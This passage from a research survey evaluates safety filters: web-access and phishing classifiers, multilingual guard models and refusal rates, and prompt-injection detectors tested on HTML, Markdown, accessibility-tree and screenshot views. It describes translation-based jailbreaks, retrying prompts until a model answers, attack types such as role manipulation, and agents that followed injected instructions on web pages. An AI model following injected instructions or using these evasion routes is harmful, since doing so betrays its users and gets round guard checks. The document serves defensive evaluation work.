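| Which country is it for? (only endings such as .com or .net) | 39–53% | 69–91% |

Access to the site helped most where the address contained little information. This suggests that cryptic addresses explain much of the low Sophos scores, and that a filter that can read pages is more likely to classify unfamiliar sites correctly. The gain was smaller when the models sorted sites into 13 topics, a task closer to the Sophos one. For this task, Bozzolan and colleagues measured the overlap between the model's labels and the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match, and the best model's score rose from 0.59 to 0.71.

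However, they did not set out to test unfamiliar sites. Many of their examples came from popularity lists or from Curlie, a web directory edited by volunteers, so these examples may have been in the models' pretraining data. The models could also answer without opening the site.

Bozzolan and colleagues also had two of the models look for pornographic sites among the top 10,000 on the Tranco list. After checking a sample by hand, they estimated that Meta's model, Muse Glimmer, classified about 99.6% of the sites correctly. Only about 5% of the sites were pornographic, so a model that flagged none would still have been about 95% accurate. But their counts also imply that Muse Glimmer caught about 97% of the pornographic sites (its recall) and that about 95% of the sites it flagged were pornographic (its precision).

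The recall figure is uncertain because the researchers checked only 150 of the 9,367 sites that both models classified as harmless. They found no errors, but a sample of that size could still contain none if the true error rate were as high as 2%, which would mean nearly 190 missed sites in addition to the roughly 520 pornographic ones in the estimate. The test also stopped at rank 10,000, so it covers only the most popular sites. Muse Glimmer needed about 20 seconds per site, so it is better suited to preparing a list in advance than to checking a page while someone waits.

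### Phishing detectors and lists of popular sites

Phishing sites imitate real ones to steal passwords or other personal data. *Role-Aware Multi-modal federated learning system for detecting phishing webpages* (2025) took its phishing examples from feeds of reported pages and its harmless ones from the Tranco and Alexa rankings of popular sites, and notes that the vast majority of phishing research uses similar sources. *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* (2026) uses popularity in the detector itself, calculating from Cisco's list of the top million domains how common each character is and how likely each of 1,319 address endings is to be legitimate. A small business's harmless site therefore looks less legitimate if its address has unusual characters or a rare ending.

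Popular sites are a biased sample of harmless sites, and sampling bias is common in research on machine learning for computer security. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least partial sampling bias in 90% of them.

In one experiment, researchers trained Android malware detectors on 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app stores, then repeated the test with malicious apps that also came from Google Play. Recall fell from 96% to 85% for one detector and from 88% to 73% for another. The address play.google.com was one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app, so the classifier had partly learned to tell app stores apart. The first detector's accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, which hid most of its drop in recall.

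We know less about how many false alarms a similar shortcut causes on small websites, but there is a good measurement of a related problem in email. In *CyberCane*, Hakim, Afzal and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of several detectors to flag 1% of the legitimate mail in older public collections. On a newer collection, the same detectors flagged 20.2–22.9% of legitimate mail. At that rate, a hospital that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day would get about 2,000 false alarms instead of 100.

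The detectors still usually scored phishing emails higher than legitimate ones, but the threshold was in the wrong place. Hakim and colleagues suggest that phishing looks much the same everywhere, because one campaign reaches many inboxes, while legitimate mail differs between organisations. If websites follow the same pattern, a detector trained on popular sites will make most of its extra mistakes on harmless small sites.

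Some researchers now look for harmless examples from more ordinary websites. *MANTIS* (2025) adds randomly chosen domains to those from four popularity lists. *PhreshPhish* (Dalton, Pargi and colleagues, 2025) takes most of its harmless examples from the browsing records of more than six million users of the security product Webroot.

Çolhak, Demirkıran and colleagues (2026), in *PhiShark2026*, drew their harmless sites at random from a list of ten million domains based on Common Crawl's link data. About 45% of their phishing pages were on free hosting services, so they chose harmless pages from the same services in similar proportions. Otherwise a classifier could learn to treat free hosting as a sign of phishing. But they left out any harmless site that Google's threat list or their own detector had flagged. This keeps undiscovered phishing pages out of the harmless set, but it also removes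 the harmless sites that existing filters wrongly flag, which are the most important ones for measuring false alarms.

Even with realistic examples, most alarms are false when phishing is rare. Dalton and colleagues tested four detectors at thresholds that caught 90% of phishing pages. When 24% of the pages were phishing, the best detector had a precision of 97%. When only five in 10,000 were phishing, its precision fell to 9%. In 10,000 such pages, it would catch four or five phishing pages and wrongly flag about 46 harmless ones. If it were biased against small sites, they would get more than their share of those false alarms.

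Dalton and colleagues found that the most common domains in phishing addresses were often legitimate services where anyone can publish a page, such as Vercel and Blogspot. Attackers can use a well-known domain for free, which weakens the case for distrusting a site just because its domain is unknown.

### False alarms on self-hosted software

Some harmless sites resemble phishing because they use self-hosted software, which people run on their own servers, so the same login page appears at many unrelated addresses. One common type of phishing detector identifies the brand a page resembles, then checks whether the address belongs to that brand. A self-hosted copy fails this check even when it is legitimate.

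In October 2025, Google's Safe Browsing service flagged all the websites on immich.cloud, a domain belonging to the team behind Immich, an open-source alternative to Google Photos. Safe Browsing supplies Chrome, Firefox and other browsers with a list of dangerous sites, so visitors saw a full-page red warning. Rasmussen (2025), in *Google flags Immich sites as dangerous*, writes that some users who ran Immich on their own servers reported the same problem.

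When the team checked Google's tool for site owners, the listed pages were all previews of new versions of Immich, which the developers use for testing. One flagged subdomain had apparently been enough to block the whole domain, including internal tools unrelated to the previews. On Blogspot, by contrast, the blogs inherit the main domain's label.

The team appealed, and Google cleared the domain within a day or two. As soon as the developers created another preview, Google flagged the domain again. Rasmussen guesses that Google's crawler finds the preview addresses on GitHub, where the team develops the software, and classifies the previews as imitations of Immich's public demo. The team decided to move the previews to a separate domain so that the next warning would do less damage. Google acknowledges that its automatic systems may misidentify a safe site as risky.

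Other browser makers get similar complaints. In an Apple developer forum thread, *Possible increase in false positive “Fraudulent Website Warning” detections in Safari (2026)*, one developer describes moving a product from a flagged domain to a new one and automatically redirecting visitors from the old address. Safari flagged the new domain when it was only hours old, while Chrome opened both without a warning. The developer suspects that Safari flagged the new domain because of the redirect. Complaints like these can't be used to calculate a false-positive rate, because they come from people with the skills to investigate, while the owner of a small shop might notice only that customers had stopped coming.

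### Moderation filters on other platforms

Moderation filters can fail on unfamiliar platforms, just as web-access filters can fail on unfamiliar sites. *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity* (2025) notes that many studies train and test a classifier on a single platform, which does not guarantee that it will work on another.

Researchers still use ready-made classifiers on smaller platforms. *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* (2025) applied Detoxify, an open classifier trained on a widely used set of labelled comments, to 110 million messages from Parler, a small social network. Detoxify gave "Time to boycott Amazon" a toxicity score of 0.10 and "Catch them and throw them all in prison" a score of 0.51. At a threshold of 0.5, the second message counts as toxic, but whether it should depends on who "they" are and what other users were discussing.

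In *Measuring Online Hate on 4chan using Pre-trained Deep Learning Models*, Bermudez-Villalva, Mehrnezhad and Toreini (2025) estimated in a similar way that 11.2% of the posts they collected from 4chan's politics board contained hate. The true share could be higher if the classifiers missed the board's coded language, or lower if they mistook its habitual swearing for hate.

The largest measured drop comes from a related field. *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing* (2026) tested classifiers that sort posts into four mental-health categories. Their F1 was 0.86–0.88 on posts from the collection they were trained on, but 0.30–0.33 on posts from Reddit.

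A new threshold would not have fixed this, because the classifiers could no longer rank content reliably. Their AUC, which measures how well scores separate the categories (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), fell from about 0.98 to 0.64–0.69 on Reddit and to about 0.60 on Twitter. In the email tests, the detectors still ranked messages well, and a better threshold would have removed most of the false alarms. Reddit and Twitter are huge, so even a popular platform can be unfamiliar to a classifier trained on data from elsewhere.

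Results on hate speech are more mixed. *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (2026) tested recent models on material from 4chan, X and the Chinese platform Weibo. The models generally did best on 4chan, the smallest of the three, where most posts are in English. On X and Weibo, some models flagged too little, so they raised few false alarms but missed a lot of hate speech. The email detectors, by contrast, flagged too much when given unfamiliar material.

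The best recent evidence that hate-speech detectors can work on unfamiliar datasets comes from a 2026 paper, *PersonaHate*. *PersonaHate* trained detectors on posts a language model wrote in the voices of invented people, then tested them on four other datasets. The best detectors had an F1 above 0.70 on three of the four. One of the four also consists of machine-written posts, which may favor detectors trained on such text. The datasets also define hate differently. Some separate it from merely offensive language, while another grades posts by severity, so a detector that followed one definition perfectly would still be marked wrong on some posts in the others.

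## How filters perform outside English

People who say that AI safety fails in other languages can mean two things. An AI model may help with a harmful request in Swahili that it would refuse in English. Or a guard model, which only labels text as harmful or harmless, may mislabel Swahili text.

A model's safe answers in a language are weak evidence that a guard will work in that language. A model that can't understand a harmful request usually can't help with it, so its confused answer does little harm and may even count as safe. A guard has to label the text whether it understands it or not, so poor understanding can cause it to miss harm or block harmless text.

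### Refusals in ten languages

In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach found that they could get past GPT-4's safeguards by translating harmful English requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. In 2024 Deng and colleagues tested models with MultiJail, a set of 315 prompts in English and nine other languages, and found that the models gave more unsafe answers in languages with less training data.

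Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, ran MultiJail on newer models and got a more complicated result. They tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, most of them at four randomness settings, for 61 configurations in total. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in every language, producing 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 scored the responses from 5 (a clear refusal) to 1 (full instructions), and the researchers counted 4 and 5 as safe. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 300 responses and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% and 97% of them.

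A plain failure rate doesn't show why a model failed. It may be careless in every language, or the language may be hard for all models, or one prompt may have come out differently in translation. To separate these causes, Zhang and colleagues borrowed a method from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here the model is the student:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

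- θ is the model's general tendency to answer safely.
- δ is how much safer (or, if negative, less safe) this model is in this language than in English.
- β is how hard it is to answer the prompt safely in English.
- γ is how much harder the language makes all prompts for all models.
- τ is how much harder this one prompt is in this language, once the formula has allowed for everything else.
- α is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.
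- σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

For English, δ, γ and τ are zero. As an invented example, suppose a prompt has α = 2 and β = 0.3, and a model has θ = 1.3. In English the sum is 2 × (1.3 − 0.3) = 2, and σ(2) gives an 88% chance of a safe answer. In Swahili, suppose δ is −0.2, γ is 0.1 and τ is 0.5. The sum falls to 2 × (1.1 − 0.9) = 0.4, and the chance of a safe answer falls to 60%. Without τ the chance would have been 80%, so most of the fall comes from this particular prompt. A developer should therefore check how the prompt reads in Swahili before retraining the model on Swahili in general.

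Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave more unsafe answers in English than in any other language: all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. Settings of the same model behave much alike, so the 22 are weaker evidence than the number suggests, but when the researchers counted only one setting per model, English was still worst for 6 of 16 models. They repeated the test on XSafety, another translated set, and English was worst for 22 of 53 configurations. These 22 were partly different from the first 22, with eight more from GPT and eight fewer from Grok.

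Most of the 16 models are small and fast, and their developers have since released newer ones. The finding still shows that less data doesn't always mean less safety.

### Refusing or not understanding

Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of prompts in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. Failure to understand the other languages seems to explain little of the difference. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to find answers in which Grok had plainly failed to understand, such as requests for a translation. These made up about 4% of answers in Javanese, 2% in Swahili and under 1% in Bengali and English. Excluding them raised the Javanese figure only to 16.1%. The researchers also read 300 pairs of answers from the configurations that did worst in English, and found detailed help in English and short refusals in the low-resource languages.

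The automated check covered only Grok and only obvious failures. A broader study, *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026), gave models harmful prompts in English and seven African languages, including Hausa, Amharic and Kiswahili. It classified each answer as refusing, helping or doing neither. The table shows percentages of all answers.

| Model | Helped, English | Helped, African languages | Refused, English | Refused, African languages | Off-target, English | Off-target, African languages |
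|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 39.9 | 38.1 | 56.3 | 17.8 | 3.8 | 44.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8 | 9.3 | 90.7 | 83.1 | 3.5 | 7.6 |
| Grok 4 | 23.1 | 9.0 | 72.1 | 78.7 | 4.8 | 12.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 17.9 | 11.6 | 78.7 | 78.1 | 3.4 | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1 | 2.4 | 76.0 | 53.6 | 21.9 | 44.0 |

GPT-3.5 was about as likely to help with harmful requests in African languages as in English, but only because nearly half of its answers in African languages were off-target. Both Grok models helped less often in African languages, as Zhang and colleagues would predict. Grok 4 also refused more often, which fits their explanation. Grok 4.3 refused no more often than in English. Its off-target answers rose by about as much as its harmful ones fell, so the whole improvement could be due to misunderstood requests.

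The off-target category is only a rough measure of misunderstanding, since Gemini 3.1 Pro presumably understood the English prompts and still gave off-target responses to 22% of them. Akinode and colleagues also found that the AI judge agreed less with native speakers in the lower-resource languages. But *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in ten African languages, where models often failed to help with harmful prompts because their answers were linguistically inadequate, not because they refused. This protection will disappear as models get better at the language.

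Zhang and colleagues found that in low-resource languages the same model was more likely to refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next. Someone who can try a prompt ten times is therefore more likely to get an answer than the model's average failure rate suggests.

### Bad translations and foreign concepts

In the formula, τ picks out prompts that become unusually hard in one language. Most of the largest gaps were in requests about physical things, such as theft and weapons, and Javanese and Swahili had more of these gaps than the other languages.

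To check whether bad translation affected τ, Zhang and colleagues compared τ with four automatic measures of translation quality and with native speakers' ratings in Chinese, Thai and Bengali. The correlation with the automatic measures was about −0.10, so translation quality accounts for about 1% of the variation in τ (0.10 squared is 0.01).

Mistranslation matters more in the extreme cases. One prompt about hot-wiring a car produced seven of the 15 largest gaps, and its Bengali version is about warming the car up. A Chinese prompt that should have been about drugging someone's drink is about drinking it in secret. Native speakers also reviewed 30 perfectly translated prompts with very large gaps. They found that 12 contained something foreign to their culture or less threatening in it, such as a request for somebody's US Social Security number.

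MultiJail is an imperfect test in English too. GPT-5.2 classified 45 of the 315 prompts as mostly or entirely innocent, including a question about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. Refusing to answer that question improves a model's safety score, even though it makes the model less useful.

### One guard for 100 languages

CREST, the guard that Bansal and Mishra trained on 13 languages to cover 100, directly tests the transfer view. They picked the 13 from clusters that only partly follow language families. Tamil is grouped with Hindi, Uzbek with Russian, and Georgian, Hebrew and Turkish with Arabic. They trained CREST on about 30,000 labelled English examples and machine translations of them into the other 12 languages.

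The larger version of CREST was tested on six English test sets and on translations of them into other languages. Its average F1 score was 0.86 in English and ranged from 0.83 (Icelandic) to 0.86 (Javanese) in 11 low-resource languages that it had not trained on. It did as well in French and Italian, which it had also not trained on, as in German and Spanish, which were in the training data. Its performance therefore appears to transfer almost perfectly to new languages.

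But four of the six sets contain only harmful prompts, so a filter that blocked everything would score a perfect 1 on them. Splitting the average by type of test set makes the results look worse.

| Test sets | English | Mean of the 11 untrained languages |
|---|---|---|
| Four sets with only harmful prompts | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Aegis 2.0 (harmful and harmless) | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| JailbreakBench behaviours (harmful and harmless) | 0.78 | 0.74 |

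The loss is about 0.04 on the sets where false alarms can be detected and close to zero on the others. CREST scored 0.69 in Thai on JailbreakBench, where a filter that blocked every prompt would score 0.67 because half of the prompts are harmless.

The same problem affects an experiment on which training languages work best. A version of CREST trained only on Hindi averaged 0.86 on six Indian languages, a version trained only on Chinese averaged 0.83, and one trained on both averaged 0.88. Bansal and Mishra conclude that the two languages complement each other. However, the combined version beat the Hindi version only on the four sets without harmless prompts and scored slightly lower on the other two, so it may just have flagged more prompts, whether harmful or harmless.

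CREST shows that a guard can detect harmful text translated into languages for which it had no labelled examples. It is much less clear how often the guard blocks harmless text in those languages.

### False alarms by language

PolyGuard (Kumar and colleagues, 2025) is the usual point of comparison for multilingual guards. It covers 17 languages and was trained on 1.9 million examples, a mix of real conversations and human-checked translations. Its test set, PolyGuardPrompts, covers the same languages. In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured an F1 on the prompts in that set of 0.89 for PolyGuard, 0.85 for the largest Qwen3Guard model and 0.66 for Meta's Llama Guard 4.

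*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from Astroware AI, describes a newer guard with translated training data in 46 languages. Its two versions scored 0.86 and 0.88 on PolyGuardPrompts, about level with PolyGuard. The developers also published error rates by language group from their own test, which few others do.

| Language group | Harmless flagged, small version | Harmful missed, small version | Harmless flagged, large version | Harmful missed, large version |
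|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |

In the Indic languages, the small version of the guard catches 94% of harmful prompts but also blocks two out of three harmless ones. Testing only on harmful prompts would miss these false positives. The large version has about five times as many parameters and is only slightly better.

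The cause of the problem in Indic and Southeast Asian languages is still unknown. The developers suggest that these languages had the smallest shares of harmful examples in the training data, but their own figures show the opposite. The share was 29% for Indic and 30% for Southeast Asian languages, compared with 28% for Arabic script, 27% for the European and Semitic group, and 25% for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. An unfamiliar script can't be the whole reason either, since Arabic and Chinese had no such problem.

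F1 can hide large differences in false alarms in well-resourced languages too. *Exstill* (2026) compares a new guard with older ones on 21 public test sets in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, German and Chinese. The new guard and a mid-sized Qwen3Guard model had F1 scores for harmful content within 0.01 of each other, but the new guard had less than half as many false alarms. It flagged 9.8% of harmless items, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and two Qwen3Guard models flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%. These results come from the new guard's developer.

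### Translating into English first

An operator can translate everything into English and use an English guard instead of building a multilingual one. There is little direct evidence on how well this works, but two comparisons provide some indirect evidence.

Bansal and Mishra tested CREST, a multilingual guard, on IndicSafe, a set of prompts specific to South Asia. CREST scored 0.82 on the prompts in Indian languages and 0.85 on the English versions. WalledGuard, a guard of similar size that handles only English, scored 0.88 on the English versions, so it did better with good translations than CREST did with the original prompts.

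The other comparison, *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025), tested guards and general language models on the same prompts in English and in seven Southeast Asian languages, including Thai, Burmese and Tamil. People wrote or corrected all the prompts. On a measure where 1 is perfect, scores averaged 0.05 to 0.06 lower in the local languages. Translating the prompts perfectly into English could recover roughly that much.

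Real translators do worse. A system that translates "hot-wiring a car" as "warming up a car" removes the harm before the guard sees the text. Some systems refuse to translate harmful text at all. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that such refusals typically removed 5% to 20% of the harmful examples in each language, and more in low-resource languages. Akinode and colleagues found that commercial language models often refused to translate their prompts into Yoruba, and that Google Translate did not reliably keep the accent marks. An operator could treat a refusal as a warning sign, but a system might also refuse to translate a news report about a murder.

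### Text that mixes languages

Many people mix two languages in one sentence, such as Hindi and English or Yoruba and English. The usual test of filters on such text is CSRT, a set of prompts that mix languages. All of the prompts are harmful, so the F1 score depends only on how many the filter flags.

Guards differ widely on this test. Zhao and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.81 for PolyGuard, equivalent to catching about 68% of prompts, and 0.56 for the largest Qwen3Guard model, or about 39%. On the single-language prompts of PolyGuardPrompts, the F1 scores of these two guards differed by only 0.04. Bansal and Mishra report an F1 of 0.92 for CREST on the first test, but a guard that flags too much would also do well on it.

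Developers often leave text that mixes languages out of the training data. *HaloGuard 1.0* lists Hinglish and Taglish (Hindi and Tagalog mixed with English) among the inputs it covers only partly, because every translated training example is in a single language. Translating the text first is not a reliable fix, since a translator designed for one language at a time may leave half the sentence untranslated.

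### What translated tests leave out

A test translated from English may include requests about the FBI, but it is unlikely to include any about forging results for WAEC, the West African school exams. Akinode and colleagues added requests of that kind and also adapted a standard English test to African settings before translating it. Models refused the adapted prompts less often than any of the others.

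Translated training data makes the problem harder to notice. A filter trained and tested on translated American examples can score high even if neither set contains a sentence that a local person would write.

Tasawong and colleagues tried to separate the effect of language from that of local knowledge. Their test has three parts. The first uses machine translations of prompts from English safety tests, corrected by native speakers. For the second, native speakers wrote clearly safe and clearly unsafe prompts about local festivals, places, public figures and customs. The third has prompts that request content encouraging people to break local taboos, such as false advice that a forbidden act is the right thing to do. The researchers wrote these prompts in English, and professionals translated them. The table gives scores for English and average scores across the local languages, where 1 is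 perfect.

| Model | General, English | General, local | Local topics, English | Local topics, local | Taboos, English | Taboos, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.40 |

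The models did better on prompts written by native speakers than on translated general prompts. Local names and native phrasing cause little trouble when the intent is clear. The models fail on prompts about taboos, and almost as badly when those prompts are in English, so the difficulty is identifying what is offensive or illegal in a given country.

The drop on taboos is partly due to how performance was measured. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines precision and recall over all thresholds and tends to be lower when fewer items are harmful. Many of the taboo prompts were too contested for a clear label, and the researchers counted those as safe. For example, Thai annotators disagreed about criticism of the royal family. But the three models whose scores the researchers examined rated such prompts as clearly safe or clearly harmful.

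Zhao and colleagues also avoided translation, by having language models extract rules from 17 AI laws and policy documents in their original languages and then write test prompts in 13 language settings, from Arabic to Turkish. Some prompts break a rule openly, while others disguise the violation as an official or technical enquiry. The table shows recall and false-positive rates.

| Guard | Recall, open | False positives, open | Recall, disguised | False positives, disguised |
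|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 67% | 22% | 21% | 2% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 44% | 6% | 4% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 94% | 27% | 72% | 0% |
| BabelGuard 7B | 99% | 6% | 97% | 19% |

These figures reflect more than differences in language. English is one of the 13 settings, the disguised prompts are designed to be hard, and some of the rules cover duties of AI developers that ordinary guards weren't trained on. The researchers built BabelGuard themselves and trained it on prompts from the same source. BabelGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard also received the relevant rule with each prompt, while the other two models had to classify prompts without the test's definition of harm. Having the rule may explain much of the difference, which would support the Nvidia team's argument that a general guard can apply a local policy when an operator supplies one.

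### How far one general model gets

The evidence supports the transfer view well for harms that are similar everywhere. GPT-4o scored only 0.03 lower in Southeast Asian languages than in English on general prompts, and 0.01 lower on local topics. Zhang and colleagues' formula also predicted refusals in a language left out of the data, with an AUC of 0.875. Whether a model refuses therefore depends more on the model and the request than on the language.

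The evidence suggests that large general models work better than purpose-built guards. Azime and colleagues found that guards were worse than general language models at recognising harmful intent in African languages and English, and GPT-4o scored highest in most columns of the Southeast Asian test results. But an operator who has to check every message may not be able to afford a large model, and performance in languages such as Tamil and Burmese, the two hardest in that test, drops the most with small guards.

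Training on local data can make up for a model's smaller size. Azime and colleagues used their African dataset to train small guards that performed about as well as models up to 30 times larger. In the taboo test, Tasawong and colleagues prompted three general models to consider the relevant country's norms. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 got slightly worse at judging prompts in the local languages. SEA-LION, a version of Gemma with extra pretraining on Southeast Asian text, improved by 0.07, although it had not been trained on the safety data. Pretraining on ordinary unlabelled text from the region was enough for the instruction to help.

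Safety filters often need to be adapted to a particular place rather than to a whole language. *TWGuard* (2026), which describes a filter adapted to Taiwan, points out that a prompt about same-sex marriage may need a different label in Taiwan than in Singapore, although people speak Mandarin in both. Understanding Mandarin is therefore not enough for a filter to choose the right label in each place.

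## How page format and old markup affect detection

A filter that handles a page's language and subject well can still misjudge the page because of the form in which it receives the text. A web page is a set of instructions for a browser. Other software has to convert those instructions into readable text, and the filter receives only the result.

### What a filter reads

A filter may read a page as HTML, Markdown, an accessibility tree or a screenshot. Most developers of AI training data instead use extracted text, which is what remains after a program called an extractor removes the code and anything it classifies as a menu or advertisement.

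HTML keeps the most information about a page, including comments and text that visitors can't see. Markdown keeps headings, links and tables but drops the rest of the code. An accessibility tree gives the role of each item, such as a button or a link. A screenshot shows only what a visitor would see, and the filter has to recognise the text in the image.

Even a page's HTML leaves out anything that a script loads later. In *Web Content Extraction*, Weninger, Palacios and colleagues (2015) found that, for many extractors, the most common last word extracted from New York Times articles was "loading...".

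Old pages cause other problems. Suppose a cleaning company put two files online in 1999 and never changed them. (The page is invented.)

```
index.html
<frameset cols="20%,80%">
  <frame src="menu.html">
  <frame src="tips.html">
</frameset>

tips.html
<table>
  <tr> <td>Never</td> <td>For a shiny sink,</td> </tr>
  <tr> <td>mix bleach with ammonia.</td> <td>use baking soda.</td> </tr>
</table>
```

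The first file uses frames, which tell the browser to show other files side by side. The second uses a table to put two tips in columns. A visitor reads down the first column to get "Never mix bleach with ammonia" (the mixture gives off toxic gas) and down the second to get "For a shiny sink, use baking soda". Software usually reads the table row by row, which mixes the two tips together.

| What the filter reads | What it gets |
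|---|---|
| HTML of index.html alone | The names of two other files, and no tips |
| HTML of tips.html | All the words, row by row, between table tags |
| Text from an extractor that drops tables | Nothing |
| Text from an extractor that keeps tables | "Never For a shiny sink, mix bleach with ammonia. use baking soda." |
| Markdown | The same words in the same order, with marks between the cells |
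| Accessibility tree | The same words in the same order, as separate items |
| Screenshot | Two columns, as a visitor sees them |

If extraction garbles a harmless page so that its text reads as advice to mix bleach with ammonia, a filter could reasonably flag it. Extraction can also split a harmful sentence into harmless pieces, which a filter could miss.

Few people build pages with frames today, but modern pages use a similar element, the iframe, to embed one document in another. On the ten news sites that Weninger and colleagues studied, the average page had 0.4 iframes in 2000 and 10 in 2015.

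A guard and the agent it protects may also read different forms of the same page. White text on a white background is in the HTML but doesn't show in a screenshot, so a guard that checks only screenshots can't protect an agent that reads HTML.

### The same page in four views

It is hard to test whether format alone changes a filter's output, because pages in different formats usually differ in other ways too. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from the AI search company Perplexity and two American universities, solved this by building 38,675 pairs of pages and producing HTML, Markdown, accessibility-tree and screenshot versions of every page. Each pair has one page with a prompt injection and a control, which is the same page without it. Most of the injections came from live websites.

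The team kept a pair only if the injection appeared in all four views and the control looked harmless in all of them. Differences between views therefore come from the format and not from missing text, but the benchmark can't show how often conversion removes an injection. Of the 48,092 pages from live websites that reached this check, 30% failed, even after the team retried failed injections elsewhere on the page up to three times. Some may have failed because the control looked harmful, so the 30% is not the share of injections lost in conversion.

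Sixteen models then classified 18,350 test pages in each of the three text views. The table shows F1 and false-positive rates (FPR) for eight of the models.

| Model | F1, HTML | F1, Markdown | F1, tree | FPR, HTML | FPR, Markdown | FPR, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 14% | 15% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 21% | 21% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 23% | 19% | 18% |
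| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 25% | 21% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 46% | 33% | 26% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 17% | 11% | 12% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 30% | 15% | 35% |

GPT-6 Astra had the highest F1 of the sixteen in every view, with almost no difference between views, but it flagged 14–15% of harmless pages. Half of the test pages contain an injection, far more than an agent would meet in practice. If an agent opened 10,000 pages and ten contained an injection, GPT-6 Astra would catch nearly all ten and wrongly flag about 1,400 harmless pages. Claude Opus 5.5 would raise only about 400 false alarms but miss about two of the ten. Both might raise fewer false alarms on ordinary pages, because the harmless test pages come from pages that had attracted injections and may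 contain an unusual number of other instructions.

The view mattered much more for some of the weaker models. GPT-OSS 20B flagged 15% of harmless pages shown as Markdown and 35% when the same words were shown as accessibility trees. No view was best for every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on accessibility trees, Claude Sonnet 5 on Markdown and DeepSeek V3.1 on HTML.

The view also affected which attacks the models caught. In Markdown, recall fell by 14 to 16 percentage points for preference overrides, tool-availability lures and role manipulation (redefining the agent's job), but by only 4 points for orders to ignore previous instructions. The surrounding source code may help models spot subtler attacks more than blunt orders, which may be easy to recognise in any format, but Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation. The agent's developer chooses the view, but an attacker who guesses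 it can pick an attack that works well in it.

Checking several views of a page raises recall. GPT-OSS reached 73.7% with its best single view and 87.7% when a flag in any of the three views counted. Chen and colleagues give no false-positive rate for this combination. It can't be lower than the 35% for accessibility trees alone, and it could be as high as 80% if the views rarely produced false alarms on the same pages. Some of the gain may come from querying the model three times rather than from the different views.

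The team also tested four smaller models on screenshots, but not the strongest models. Three of the four were also tested on text, and all three did worse on screenshots. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's F1 was slightly lower, at 0.79 compared with 0.83 in its best text view. GPT-5.4 nano's F1 fell from 0.78 to 0.38, and its recall on screenshots was only about 25%.

Fifteen of the models also carried out a task on each attacked page. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it flagged the same page in the separate classification test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 20% of pages, and GPT-6 Astra did so on 1.6%. The agents' instructions encouraged them to follow injections by telling them to finish the whole job without asking for confirmation. Still, it can make sense to check a page separately before an agent reads it, even if the same model does both jobs.

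In 24.4% of the pairs, the injection shared no language with the page, and most of these were English injections on pages in other languages. A filter that looks for attacks only in the page's main language would miss these injections. Tests with fixed injections also understate the risk, because attackers who can revise a failed injection succeed far more often.

### A small detector trained on the pairs

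Chen and colleagues trained their own detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on 29,500 of the pairs. It consists of one model for the three text views and another for screenshots, each with 0.8 billion parameters.

Training on pairs removes a shortcut. If the attacked pages came from forums and the harmless ones from news sites, a detector could score well by recognising forums, much as the Android malware detectors learned to recognise app stores. The two pages in a pair have the same topic, layout and source, so only the injection distinguishes them. Training minimises this quantity for each pair:

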